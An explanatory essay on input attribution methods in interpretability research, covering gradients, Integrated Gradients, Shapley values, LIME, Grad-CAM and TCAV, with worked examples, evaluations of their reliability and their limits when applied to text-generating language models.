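# What Interpretability Should Explain in Large Language Models, Beyond Input Attribution

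## What does input attribution explain, and how is it computed?

Interpretability research tries to explain how trained machine-learning models arrive at their outputs. Most of these models are neural networks, which turn an input into an output through a long series of simple arithmetic steps. A training process, not a programmer, sets the numbers that govern those steps, called parameters. A large network has billions of parameters, and reading them doesn't explain why the network labelled a photograph "wolf" or continued a sentence with "Paris".

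Input attribution became the usual way to answer such questions in the 2010s, when much of deep learning was image classification. For a given output, an attribution method scores each part of the input, such as a pixel or a word, by how much it contributed. Colouring the image or text by score produces a heatmap. Large language models, the text-generating networks behind chatbots, have since led many researchers to look for other things to explain. Whether they need to depends on what attribution scores mean, and explaining that takes some definitions and a little calculus.

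### The thing explained and the things that explain it

Philosophers of science call the phenomenon to be explained the explanandum, and whatever explains it the explanans. A full explanation also includes a link between the two. On the most common account that link is causal, so the explanans has to make a difference to the explanandum. Freiesleben and König (2023) brought this vocabulary to explainable AI in *Dear XAI Community, We Need to Talk!* and complained that researchers kept proposing explanation techniques without saying what purpose they served. When the subject is a model, a plainer name for the explanandum is the explanatory target, which is the fact about the model that an explanation should account for.

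Input attribution explains a single number. In their survey of the mathematics, *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, Sarpong and Commey (2026) write the model as a function f that takes a list of input values and returns one real number. A classifier with a thousand classes produces a thousand raw scores, called logits, and f returns the logit of the class the user picked. The explanation is a list of numbers, one for each part of the input.

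The same photograph therefore has one heatmap for each of the classifier's classes. In *Why Should I Trust You?*, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) ran Google's Inception network on a picture containing an acoustic guitar. The network gave "electric guitar" a probability of 0.32, "acoustic guitar" 0.24 and "Labrador" 0.21, and the researchers produced a separate explanation for each label. The explanation for "electric guitar" highlighted the fretboard, which makes the mistake understandable. Each heatmap explains only the score for one label, not the network as a whole.

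Most methods also need a baseline, an input that represents the absence of whatever might receive credit. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) compares this to ordinary blame, in which people hold a cause responsible by considering what would have happened without it. For images, the baseline is often a black image. These methods subtract the model's score on the baseline from its score on the real input, then divide the difference among the parts of the input.

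Freiesleben and König also distinguish a justification, which gives good reasons for a decision, from an explanation, which gives the actual reasons. A heatmap that highlights a dog's face seems to give a good reason for the label "dog", and people may accept it for that reason alone, even though the network could have relied on something else.

### From tokens to a next-token score

Nearly all large language models are transformers, a type of network that computes its output in several steps. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) describes them in order. A tokenizer first splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. The model then uses a table to look up a list of numbers for each token, a vector called the token's embedding.

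The embedding is the starting value of the residual stream, a vector at each token position that every layer reads from and adds to. In *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) compare the residual stream to a communication channel, because it does no processing of its own and the layers exchange information only through it. The vector may have hundreds of entries in a small model and tens of thousands in a large one. OpenAI's GPT-3 (2020) has 96 layers.

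Each layer has two parts. One is a set of attention heads, which move information between positions. For the token at position i, a head computes a weight aᵢⱼ for every position j up to and including i. The weights add up to one. The head multiplies each of those positions' vectors by a learned matrix W, takes the weighted sum and adds it to the stream at i:

xᵢ ← xᵢ + Σⱼ≤ᵢ aᵢⱼ xⱼ W

All the heads in a layer work in parallel, each with its own weights and matrix. The other part of the layer, the feed-forward or MLP block, works on one position at a time:

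xᵢ ← xᵢ + g(xᵢ W_in) W_out

Here g is a function with a bend in it, applied to each number separately. A common choice in neural networks is the ReLU, which leaves positive numbers alone and replaces negative ones with zero. Each number that comes out of g belongs to one neuron, and a layer typically has about four times as many neurons as the residual stream has entries. An activation is any number, or list of numbers, that the network computes on the way while it processes an input, so the term covers the neurons' values and the states of the residual stream alike. (These formulas leave out a rescaling step called layer normalisation.)

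After the last layer, one more matrix turns the vector at the final position into a logit for every token in the vocabulary. An operation called softmax converts the logits into probabilities, and the system draws a token, adds it to the text and runs the network again. An answer of 500 tokens takes 500 such predictions. To apply input attribution, a researcher has to pick one of these predictions and one token, whose logit or probability becomes f. The target can also be the difference between two logits. Ferrando and colleagues give the example of a model that continues "A report about the Impressionists" with "has", where a researcher might want to know why it predicted "has" rather than "have". Either way, input attribution treats the 96 layers in between only as a way of computing that number from the input.

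### Gradients, Integrated Gradients and Shapley values

The gradient of f at an input x is the list of its partial derivatives, ∂f/∂xᵢ. Each one measures how fast the output changes when xᵢ changes slightly and everything else is held fixed. In *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013) motivated its use with a classifier whose score is a weighted sum of pixels, where the size of a pixel's weight shows how much the pixel matters. A deep network is not a weighted sum, but near any one image it can be approximated by one whose weights are the gradient. A single backward pass, the same operation used in training, computes the whole gradient.

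A gradient measures sensitivity, which differs from contribution. In a weighted sum, what a pixel adds to the total is its weight times its value, and carrying this over to deep networks gives gradient times input:

score for xᵢ = xᵢ × ∂f/∂xᵢ

Both scores depend on the gradient at a single point, which can be misleading. Sundararajan and colleagues illustrate this with the function f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x), which rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1 and then stays flat. At x = 2 the gradient is zero, so both methods give x no credit, even though x is the only input and changing it from the baseline of 0 to 2 raises the output from 0 to 1.

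Their remedy, Integrated Gradients, collects the slope along the whole straight line from a baseline x′ to the input x:

IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

The variable α runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the input. For the flat function above, the slope is 1 over the first half of the line and 0 over the second, so its average is ½. Multiplying this by the distance of 2 gives a score of 1, which equals the rise in the output. Integrated Gradients scores always add up to f(x) − f(x′), a property called completeness. In practice, a computer approximates the integral with a sum over points on the line. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 points were enough in most cases and used 100 to 1,000 for a translation network.

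Shapley values come from the theory of cooperative games, where they divide a payoff among players who earned it together. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, treat the input parts as the players. Let v(S) be the model's output when only the parts in the set S are present. With n parts in all, the score of part i is

φᵢ = Σ over all S without i of [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

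where |S| is the number of parts in S. The formula looks worse than it is. Bring in the parts one at a time, note how much the output changes when part i arrives, repeat this for every possible order of arrival, and take the average.

Defining v is difficult because most networks cannot run with part of their input missing. One option is to fill the gaps with baseline values. Lundberg and Lee's version, SHAP, defines v(S) as the model's expected output given the known parts, S. Sarpong and Commey regard the choice of how to represent missing inputs as often the most consequential in the method, since different choices can give different scores for the same prediction.

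The case for Shapley values rests on a uniqueness theorem. Lundberg and Lee consider all methods that approximate the output with a constant plus one score for each part that is present. They require the constant and scores to add up to the output, absent parts to get zero, and scores to be consistent. Consistency means that if a model changes so that a part's effect grows or stays the same regardless of which other parts are present, the part's score must not fall. For a given definition of absence, only Shapley values meet all of these conditions. An image of 100 by 100 pixels has 10,000 parts and 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ subsets, too many to evaluate, so any practical version uses samples or approximations.

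Because tokens are discrete, gradient methods for text work on embeddings, which give each token hundreds or thousands of values, and then combine the results into one score per token, for instance by summing gradient times input over the whole vector. Sundararajan and colleagues used a vector of zeros as the baseline for text. This vector corresponds to no actual word, but it works well because training tends to leave unimportant words with small embeddings. Bau Lab's *Week 7*, a set of university course notes on attribution, lists padding tokens, average embeddings and random text as alternatives, and advises researchers to always justify their choice because it can change the scores dramatically.

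### A worked example

For example, the function f(x₁, x₂) = x₁ · x₂ outputs 6 at the input (2, 3) and 0 at the baseline (0, 0), so there is a difference of 6 to divide between x₁ and x₂.

The derivative of the product x₁x₂ is x₂ with respect to x₁ and x₁ with respect to x₂, so the gradient at (2, 3) is (3, 2). Gradient times input gives 2 × 3 = 6 for x₁ and 3 × 2 = 6 for x₂. The two scores add up to 12, twice the output of 6. Each factor gets credit for the full output because setting either one to zero while keeping the other lowers the output by 6.

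Integrated Gradients uses the line from the baseline to the input, which consists of the points (2α, 3α) for α from 0 to 1. The slope in the direction of x₁ is 3α, which averages 1.5 along the line, so the attribution to x₁ is 2 × 1.5 = 3. The slope in the direction of x₂ is 2α, which averages 1, so the attribution to x₂ is 3 × 1 = 3.

Shapley values average each input's contribution over the two orders in which x₁ and x₂ can be changed from 0 to their actual values. If x₁ changes first, the output stays at 0, since f(0, 0) = f(2, 0) = 0, so x₁ gets no credit and x₂ gets all 6. If x₂ changes first, x₁ gets all 6. Each input therefore gets an average of 3.

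| Method | Score for x₁ | Score for x₂ | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 3 | 2 | 5 |
| Gradient times input | 6 | 6 | 12 |
| Integrated Gradients | 3 | 3 | 6 |
| Shapley values | 3 | 3 | 6 |

Changing the baseline changes the attributions, even though the function and input stay the same. With a baseline of (1, 1) instead of (0, 0), the difference to divide is 6 − 1 = 5, and both Integrated Gradients and Shapley values attribute 2 to x₁ and 3 to x₂.

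Integrated Gradients and Shapley values can disagree. Sundararajan and colleagues, who introduced Integrated Gradients, give the example of min(x₁, x₂) at (1, 3) with a baseline of zero. Integrated Gradients assigns the whole output of 1 to x₁, because x₁ is the smaller number all along the straight line from the baseline to the input. Shapley values assign ½ to each input, because the output stays at zero until both inputs have changed from their baseline values. The researchers concede that preferring one result over the other seems "somewhat subjective".

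The product also shows what the scores leave out. A different function, 1.5x₁ + x₂, has the same output of 6 at (2, 3), and with a baseline of zero, Integrated Gradients and Shapley values again give 3 and 3. The explanations are identical even though one function multiplies its inputs and the other takes a weighted sum. The scores may satisfy someone who wants to know how much each input counted, but they show very little about what the function does with the inputs.

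Input attribution does not explain the inside of a network, and this is partly deliberate. Sundararajan and colleagues require that two networks with the same output for every input receive the same scores, even if they are built differently. They call this axiom implementation invariance. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) explains that without it, scores might carry information about a network's architecture. Sundararajan and colleagues criticize two rival methods, DeepLIFT and layer-wise relevance propagation, because both can violate the axiom. Implementation invariance makes sense for explaining the relation between input and output, but it prevents the scores from explaining the procedure a network follows, because two networks that reach the same outputs by different procedures must get the same explanation. Sundararajan and colleagues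 acknowledge in their conclusion that they addressed neither the interactions between inputs nor "the logic employed by the network".

### Why the methods suited image classifiers

Simonyan and colleagues called these heatmaps saliency maps and produced them for a network that sorted photographs into 1,000 classes. They noted that Baehrens and others had used a similar technique in 2010 on an older kind of classifier. To show that the maps carried real information, Simonyan's team used them to draw boxes around objects in a public competition. With five guesses allowed per image, the method missed on 46.4% of the test images, compared with 29.9% for the winner. That was respectable for a network trained only on labels, without object locations.

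Three widely used methods followed within a few years. LIME (Ribeiro et al., 2016) needs no access to the network's internals. It divides an image into patches of similar pixels, greys out random sets of patches, and records the class probability each time. It then fits a weighted sum that predicts this probability from which patches are visible, counting samples more heavily the closer they are to the original image, and uses each patch's weight in the sum as its score.

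In LIME's best-known demonstration, its inventors deliberately trained a bad classifier on 20 photographs in which every wolf stood in snow and no husky did, so it learned to detect snow. They showed ten of its predictions to 27 graduate students who had taken a machine-learning course. At first, 10 students trusted the classifier and 12 mentioned snow as a possible cue. After seeing the heatmaps, 3 trusted it and 25 mentioned snow. This is good evidence that attribution can expose a fault, though this fault was easy to show in a heatmap because it lay in one visible region of the picture.

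Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, went inside the network for their scores. Image classifiers of the time passed a picture through layers of pattern detectors, each of which produced a small map of where its pattern occurred. Grad-CAM takes the maps Aᵏ from the last such layer and weights each by αₖ, the average gradient of the class score with respect to that map:

heatmap = ReLU(Σₖ αₖ Aᵏ)

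Grad-CAM's heatmap is coarse, with a grid of 14 by 14 cells for some common networks, but it separates the classes well. On a photograph of a cat and a dog, earlier pixel-level methods produced nearly the same heatmap for both labels, while Grad-CAM highlighted only the animal that matched the label. Although Grad-CAM uses internal activations, it still explains the class score. In 2017, Lundberg and Lee introduced SHAP and showed that LIME, DeepLIFT and layer-wise relevance propagation all share the same additive form.

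An image classifier is close to an ideal subject for input attribution. Its input has a fixed size, and it returns one label after one pass through the network, so the score of that label covers most of what a user could want explained. A black picture makes a plausible baseline. People can also take in a heatmap over a photograph immediately. Calderon and Reichart (2024) point out in *On Behalf of the Stakeholders* that this advantage does not carry over to long and complex text. Researchers soon began to test how far people's confidence in the heatmaps was justified.

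Around the time the first saliency maps appeared, Zeiler and Fergus (2013), in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, visualised what the intermediate layers of an image classifier responded to. But attribution gained more traction while classification dominated the field, according to a short history by Davies and Khakzar (2024) in *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability*. In those years, "interpretation" of a deep network most often meant saliency. After the arrival of foundation models, large networks that learn from broad data and then serve many different tasks, the word more often meant studying what a network represents and which algorithms it runs. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) describes the newer aim of extracting the knowledge and structures inside a network that cause its predictions. Davies and Khakzar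 compare the change to psychology's move in the 1960s from behaviourism, which studied only stimulus and response, to the study of mental processes, but they regard the two approaches as complementary.

Calderon and Reichart used a language model to classify about 2,000 papers on the interpretability of language systems. People who apply these systems in other fields showed less interest in internal components than developers did, and they favoured SHAP and LIME, probably because the software is easy to use. That preference is reasonable for a physician who needs to know what drove the prediction for one patient. But a score for each word of the prompt will not show a developer where a fact is stored in the network's neurons or how to correct it.

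## How reliable is input attribution on the image classifiers it was built for?

Checking a heatmap is hard because nobody knows what the right heatmap looks like. The wolf-and-husky demonstration avoided this problem because its designers had planted the fault. With an ordinary classifier, a researcher may be able to judge the heatmap only by whether it looks plausible, and a plausible heatmap might not reflect what the network did.

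*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) compared heatmaps from published attribution methods with the output of an edge detector, a classical image-processing tool that marks sharp transitions in a picture. Some of the heatmaps looked strikingly similar to that output, even though an edge detector uses no classifier or training data. The researchers therefore tested whether a heatmap changes when the network changes, which is a weaker requirement than correctness.

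### The randomisation tests

In their main test, they replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers and compared the heatmaps for the same image before and after. In one version they randomised the layers in turn, starting nearest the output, until nothing the network had learned was left. In another they randomised a single layer and kept the rest. They ran the test on Google's Inception v3, trained on ImageNet photographs and randomised in 17 steps, and on several small networks trained on handwritten digits (MNIST) or pictures of clothing (Fashion MNIST).

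In a companion test, the researchers shuffled the training labels and trained a new network until it had memorised more than 95% of them. This network does no better than chance on new images. If its heatmaps match those of a network trained on the correct labels, they can't explain anything about how images relate to labels.

Guided Backpropagation did worst. This variant of the gradient discards negative values at each ReLU in the backward pass, which gives crisp, attractive pictures, but its heatmaps barely changed even when every weight was random. The same was true of Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies those heatmaps by Grad-CAM's coarser ones. The plain gradient and Grad-CAM did change, and Adebayo and colleagues counted both as passing. A later review, *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (2023), also counts only two of the tested methods as fully passing.

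Integrated Gradients and gradient times input had mixed results. The outline of a bird stayed visible after several blocks of Inception were randomized, and similarity measures that ignored the sign of the scores stayed high. With signs included, the correlation fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomized. Both methods multiply the gradient by the pixel values, so even a random gradient produces a noisy copy of the photograph in which the bird is still visible.

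### Objections to the tests

An earlier paper from the same group, *Local Explanation Methods for Deep Neural Networks Lack Sensitivity to Parameter Values* (2018), was more critical of the methods. Sundararajan and Taly, two of the inventors of Integrated Gradients, pointed out in their reply, *A Note about* (2018), that nearly 80% of the pixels in a typical MNIST image are black. With a black baseline, Integrated Gradients gives all these pixels a score of zero, whatever the network does. Two heatmaps that share so many zeros have a rank correlation close to 1 when the scores are compared by absolute value.

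When Sundararajan and Taly counted only the pixels that weren't black, the correlation dropped to about 0.4, roughly the same as for two random heatmaps each multiplied by the same image. When they restored the signs, it dropped to zero. They argued only that the experiment hadn't shown the method to be untrustworthy. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* reached a mixed verdict because it reported correlations both with and without signs.

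Another objection is that an MNIST picture contains one digit and nothing else, so even an untrained network may give a heatmap that highlights the digit. Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, built tasks in which a trained network has to ignore part of the picture. In one, they put two photographs side by side, such as an espresso and a baboon, and only the espresso determined the label. Guided Backpropagation passed this test, highlighting just the espresso for the trained network and both photographs for an untrained one. Its heatmaps therefore depend at least partly on what the network has learned. But for an ordinary photograph of a single object, the heatmap may still look the same whether or not the network has learned anything.

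Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, questioned the measurement itself. A method that returned random noise would get an excellent score, because two random noise patterns don't resemble each other. Gradients in ReLU networks are also noisy, which helps them pass. Randomising from the top also leaves the lower layers intact at first. If those layers don't respond to the surface of a lake, no later layer can, so a faithful heatmap should leave the lake blank both before and after the upper layers are randomised.

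Binder and colleagues then compared the methods by blurring the regions that each heatmap scored highest and measuring how the network's output changed. In this test, Guided Backpropagation clearly beat the gradient, gradient times input and Integrated Gradients, the reverse of its position in the randomisation test. Binder and colleagues concluded that randomisation should not be used to rank methods.

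Some of the same researchers later tried to repair the test in two ways in *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Hedström, Weber and colleagues, 2024). The first version averages heatmaps over 50 slightly noisy copies of the image, which removes much of the speckle. The second measures how much more disordered a heatmap becomes once all the weights are random. When they ran the second version on ten attribution methods, no method was best across the tasks, and none produced heatmaps as disordered as a fully random network should make them.

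The critics agree that an explanation of a model should depend on the model, but they dispute how much passing or failing the test reveals. In any case, passing does not show that a heatmap is accurate, since a heatmap can change with the network and still highlight the wrong pixels.

Tests that remove pixels are more ambitious, but they have their own problems. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026) recounts how Hooker and colleagues deleted the highest-scored pixels, retrained the networks and found that several attribution methods did about as well as a random ranking. Later work showed that filling the gaps with a fixed value can distort such results. The results also depend on the size of the deleted patches and on which class's score is tracked.

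Reliability is still a problem on newer architectures. *HiLRP* (2026) compared 14 methods on 10 architectures and found that no earlier method was reliable on every family of vision transformers, which are image networks built like language models. It also found that one common measure of faithfulness was indistinguishable from noise wherever it could be computed. Attribution methods also disagree with one another. Krishna and colleagues, cited by Sarpong and Commey, studied six methods on four tasks and found that the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5.

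### A theorem about what the scores reveal

Disagreement on its own doesn't show that any particular method is wrong. In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) asked the more practical question of whether a user can tell from the scores what the model would do if an input changed slightly. People often read scores this way. The paper cites a study of clinical trials that took Shapley values near zero to mean that an eligibility criterion had no effect on the trial's survival results.

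Their theorem covers attribution methods with two properties:

- **Complete:** the scores add up to the model's output minus its average output on the baseline.
- **Linear:** if the model is a sum of separate functions, f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + …, each input gets the score that the method would give its own function alone.

Integrated Gradients and SHAP have both properties. The plain gradient isn't complete.

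The trouble already appears with a single input. Take a baseline of 0, an actual input of 1 and two models:

f(x) = x

g(x) = 4x up to x = 0.5, and 3 − 2x after that

Both models output 0 at the baseline and 1 at the input. Each has only one input variable, so any complete method must give it a score of 1. Integrated Gradients gets this score for g by averaging a slope of 4 over half the line and −2 over the other half. But the same small increase in x, from 1 to 1.1, raises f to 1.1 and lowers g to 0.8.

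Conversely, two models that are identical near the input can get different attributions, because the score also depends on the model's output at a distant baseline that the user may not care about. Let h(x) equal x from 0.5 upwards and 9x − 4 below that. Near the input, h is identical to f, but at the baseline it outputs −4, so its attribution is 5 instead of 1.

Bilodeau and colleagues turn this into a hypothesis test. For example, the null hypothesis might be that raising x raises the output, and the alternative that raising x lowers it. The user decides whether to reject the null hypothesis from the attribution alone, and the decision may be partly random. Specificity is the probability of keeping the null hypothesis when it is true, and sensitivity is the probability of rejecting it when the alternative is true. Each is the worst case over all models that fit the relevant hypothesis.

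Since f and g have the same attribution, the user must reject with the same probability p for both. For f, the null hypothesis is true and the user keeps it with probability 1 − p. For g, the alternative is true and the user rejects with probability p. Specificity therefore can't exceed 1 − p and sensitivity can't exceed p, which gives the inequality in the theorem:

specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

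Someone who ignores the model and flips a fair coin gets a sensitivity and a specificity of 0.5, while someone who always rejects gets a sensitivity of 1 and a specificity of 0. "No better than random guessing" means that no rule for reading the scores guarantees a better trade-off than these, not that conclusions drawn from the scores are wrong half the time on every model.

The general theorem needs two assumptions. The first is that the input can vary continuously around its actual value and that the baseline puts some weight outside the neighbourhood of interest, as a black image usually does. The second is that the class of possible models contains, for each model, others that behave the same way in the neighbourhood and continue outside it in straight-line pieces, as g and h do. ReLU networks of reasonable size can represent such functions. Under these assumptions, any local behaviour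 can occur with any attribution score.

Training might rarely produce functions as awkward as g, and the theorem can't rule this out because it concerns the worst case. Bilodeau and colleagues also have a result about averages, for models of the form axⁿ − x with the coefficient a drawn from a bell curve. At x = 1, for a range of baselines, the sign of a complete and linear attribution disagrees with the model's slope between 25% and 50% of the time. These models are very simple, and they aren't trained networks.

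### Experiments on eight datasets

The researchers therefore also trained real networks. Five of the datasets were tables on wine origin, credit approval, chess outcomes, proteins in *E. coli* bacteria and the age of abalone. The other three were the image collections MNIST, Fashion MNIST and CIFAR-10, which contains small colour photographs. For each dataset, they trained ten networks from different random starting points and took 20 test examples. They varied one input at a time by up to 10% of its range and recorded the network's response, which gave them correct answers to compare with the scores.

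The two tasks are algorithmic recourse and spurious feature detection. In algorithmic recourse, a user, such as a loan applicant, wants to know whether to raise or lower an input to increase the output. In spurious feature detection, the user wants to know whether the output responds to an input it should ignore, such as a watermark on an X-ray.

SHAP and Integrated Gradients did little better than random guessing in almost every experiment. The gradient, LIME and SmoothGrad (which averages gradients over noisy copies of the input) did much better on some of the tabular datasets, but all the methods were close to guessing on the image datasets.

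The result for images is a little less damning than it sounds. Bilodeau and colleagues treated each pixel as a separate input and tested a sample of ten pixels at a time, whereas people usually judge whole regions of a heatmap. An explanation could be useless for single pixels and still point to the right part of the picture. The results for tabular data don't have this problem, since each column is something a user might want to change.

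### Asking the model directly

Their remedy is to decide exactly what the user wants to know and then run the model on changed inputs to find out. To check whether the output depends on a watermark, for example, a researcher can vary the watermark at random and see whether the output moves by more than some threshold ε. This test raises no false alarms, so its specificity is 1. For a single input, n evaluations give

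sensitivity = 1 − (1 − 2ε/(Lδ))ⁿ

where δ is the size of the range to search and L is a limit on how steeply the output can change. With L = 1, a range of 5% and a threshold of 1%, the expression becomes 1 − 0.6ⁿ, so five evaluations already give a sensitivity of 92%.

However, the number of model evaluations required grows exponentially with the number of inputs that vary together. For a watermark of ten pixels, Bilodeau and colleagues estimate that a sensitivity above 90% takes roughly 20,000 evaluations. That is feasible for a small classifier, but testing a whole photograph is infeasible without some knowledge of the model's structure. There are faster methods that search for important regions, but the researchers note that nobody has established which tasks these methods provably work for.

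Attribution is still useful in some cases. If a model is a weighted sum, all the methods in the experiments recover its behaviour exactly. If a model is smooth, its gradient predicts the model's response to a small enough change in one input with a sensitivity and specificity of 1. SHAP and Integrated Gradients lack this guarantee, however small the change, because their scores depend on the baseline. The successes on tabular data show that simple methods can also help with a well-defined task, but a user can't know in advance which method will work without knowing more about the model.

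### From pixels to concepts

Been Kim, a Google researcher who worked on both the randomisation tests and the theorem, had already helped develop an alternative to scoring pixels. Pixels are an awkward unit of explanation because people don't describe a zebra as a list of brightness values. In *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017) proposed explaining a classifier with concepts that people already use, such as "striped".

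The user collects pictures of striped things and a set of random pictures, runs both sets through the network, and records the activations at one layer. The user then trains a linear classifier to separate the two sets of activations. The concept activation vector, v, is perpendicular to the classifier's boundary and points from "not striped" towards "striped" in that layer's activation space.

To see whether stripes matter for the label "zebra", the researcher measures how fast the zebra score rises when the activations move a little in that direction:

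S(x) = ∇h(a) · v

Here, a is the layer's activation for image x, and h is the rest of the network, from that layer to the zebra score. The TCAV score is the share of zebra images for which S(x) is positive. TCAV still explains a class score, but it uses a human concept and covers a whole class of images instead of a single image.

Any set of pictures produces a vector, but the vector may be meaningless, so Kim and colleagues repeat the procedure, typically 500 times with different random pictures, and keep a concept only if its scores differ consistently from 0.5. On two widely used Google networks, the method linked stripes to zebras and red to fire engines. It also showed that the concept "female" was highly relevant to the label "apron", a bias that a heatmap of one photograph would not easily reveal.

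"Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution" compared TCAV with heatmaps in an experiment where the researchers could work out what each network relied on. They wrote captions such as "cab" onto pictures of cabs, cucumbers and zebras, and trained four networks on versions in which different shares of the captions were wrong. A network could learn to recognise the object or read the caption. The researchers tested which it had done by using pictures without captions, and the TCAV scores closely matched the results.

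Fifty people then looked at heatmaps from two of the networks, made with Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad, and judged whether the picture or the caption had mattered more to the network. They answered correctly 52% of the time, when guessing would have given 50%, and were about as confident when they were wrong as when they were right. The dataset was small and artificial, but the question suited heatmaps well because the caption and the object were in different parts of the image.

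A trial on a network that grades diabetic eye disease shows how concepts can help diagnose errors. The network often rated mild cases as moderate. For the mild grade, TCAV gave a fairly high score to a type of aneurysm that doctors associate with more severe disease. The doctor advising the team said she would like to tell the model to give those aneurysms less weight for mild cases.

Concept vectors can also mislead. Nicolson, Schut and colleagues (2024) showed in *Explaining Explainability* that vectors for the same concept at different layers needn't have the same effect on the output, so a TCAV score describes only one layer. A vector labelled "striped" may also encode "red" if the two often occur together, or respond mainly to stripes on the right of the picture. In a skin cancer classifier, they found that the choice of comparison pictures substantially changed what a concept vector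 meant. They recommend testing several layers and checking how related concepts overlap. Even then, TCAV can only test concepts for which someone has thought to collect pictures.

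## What does input attribution miss in a deep model that writes text?

Input attribution is easy to apply to a language model that writes only one token, but difficulties start with the second. Christoph Molnar, who wrote a textbook on interpretable machine learning, argues in *Old-School Interpretability for LLMs* that a language model is just a classifier whose labels are the tokens in its vocabulary, about 200,000 of them for OpenAI's GPT-5. His example is the eight-token prompt "Is this the Krusty Krab?", for which the most likely next token was "No", with a probability of about 36%. Attributing the logarithm of that probability to the prompt gives eight Shapley values, one per token.

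### Which number, and which parts of the prompt?

For a six-token answer, Molnar's prompt needs a table of 8 × 6 = 48 scores. A 12,000-token prompt with a 500-token answer would need six million. The table also omits the effect of the answer's earlier tokens, because Molnar keeps them fixed while he varies the prompt. In a long answer, those tokens may affect the next one more than the prompt does.

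One way to avoid the table is to explain a single number that covers the whole answer. Kang, Butler and colleagues (2025), in *SPEX*, hide parts of the prompt and record the average log-probability per token that the model still gives its original answer. Shilpika, Graziani and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models*, compare two probabilities of the full response r:

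score of token i = log [ P(r | prompt) / P(r | prompt with token i unknown) ]

The denominator averages over every token that could stand in position i, weighted by the probability the model gives each one in that context, so the user doesn't have to choose a baseline. But both numbers depend on the exact wording of the answer. If hiding a word only makes the model rephrase its answer, the score still changes.

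A contrastive score explains only the difference between two logits, such as those for "has" and "have" in the earlier example, so anything that raises both equally cancels out. Someone still has to choose the two tokens and the position at which to compare them.

The user also has to decide what counts as a part of the input. Kang and colleagues use single words for film reviews, sentences for questions about Wikipedia articles, and whole documents for a system that looks up its sources. A reader can use a document's score to decide which source to check, but not to find which sentence in it mattered. In Molnar's example, the three tokens of "Palm Coast" count as one part, which the software replaces with other place names instead of deleting. The sentence stays plausible, but the score measures the effect of naming Palm Coast rather than another place, not the effect of naming a place at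 all.

### Words that act together

Kang and colleagues illustrate another gap with the sentence "Her acting never fails to impress". Methods that score one word at a time give both "never" and "fails" a positive score, although "fails" is hardly praise. Some invented numbers show how this happens. Suppose a model's score for positive sentiment depends as follows on which of the two words is visible:

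| Visible words | Score |
|---|---|
| "never" and "fails" | 2 |
| Only "never" | −2 |
| Only "fails" | −2 |
| Neither | 1 |

Adding "never" first lowers the score by 3, and adding it second raises the score by 4. Its Shapley value is the average, 0.5, and "fails" gets the same. The interaction is the pair's effect beyond the sum of the two words' separate effects, which is 2 − (−2) − (−2) + 1 = 7. The two Shapley values don't show this interaction. An interaction score would also distinguish the product x₁x₂ from the weighted sum 1.5x₁ + x₂, which had identical Shapley values in the earlier example. With a baseline of zero, their interactions are 6 and 0.

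The obstacle is the number of combinations. A thousand words form about half a million pairs and 166 million triples, and earlier methods, which tried them all, coped with only about 20 inputs. SPEX handles about 1,000 by assuming that few combinations matter. It writes the model's output as

f(m) = Σₖ (−1)^(m·k) F(k)

where m is a list of ones and zeros that marks the visible words, k marks a combination of words in the same way, and F(k) is that combination's weight. (In the example, the pair has a weight of 1.75 and the three other weights are −0.25.) SPEX chooses which words to hide according to an error-correcting code, a technique for recovering messages sent over noisy lines. This lets it find the few large weights from far fewer runs of the model than there are combinations.

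It still takes about 20,000 runs for a prompt with 100 parts. *ProxySPEX* (Butler, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) cuts this roughly tenfold by using another regularity: when a large combination of parts matters, the smaller ones inside it usually matter too. The method hides random parts of the prompt, fits decision trees to the model's outputs, and reads the interactions off the trees. On four datasets, its explanations predicted the model's output on new masked prompts about 15% to 25% better than the best method without interactions. However, the random masks hide half the prompt on average, so the test mostly covers text that no user would write.

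*SPEX* describes a modified trolley problem in which the trolley is heading away from the five people on the track. GPT-4o mini had to judge the statement "You should not pull the lever" and wrongly answered "false" 92.1% of the time. SHAP attributed the error mostly to the two occurrences of "trolley". SPEX found an interaction among four words, the two occurrences of "trolley", "pulling" and "lever", that pushed the model towards the wrong answer. Kang and colleagues suspect that the model is overfitted to the original problem.

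*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026) gives a fact-checking example in which the useful information is that the name "Rodney" occurs in both the claim and the evidence. Interaction methods are useful here because scores for pairs of tokens or longer spans can represent that match, while scores for single tokens can't. However, SPEX, one such method, fails if many combinations matter at once, and people have to read through the interactions it finds. Butler and colleagues see finding out which combinations matter as a step before studying how the model computes with them.

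### What the prompt does not contain

If Kang and colleagues are right about the trolley, the mistake comes mainly from the familiar puzzle, which the model learned in training. A heatmap can't show this cause because it scores only the text in the input.

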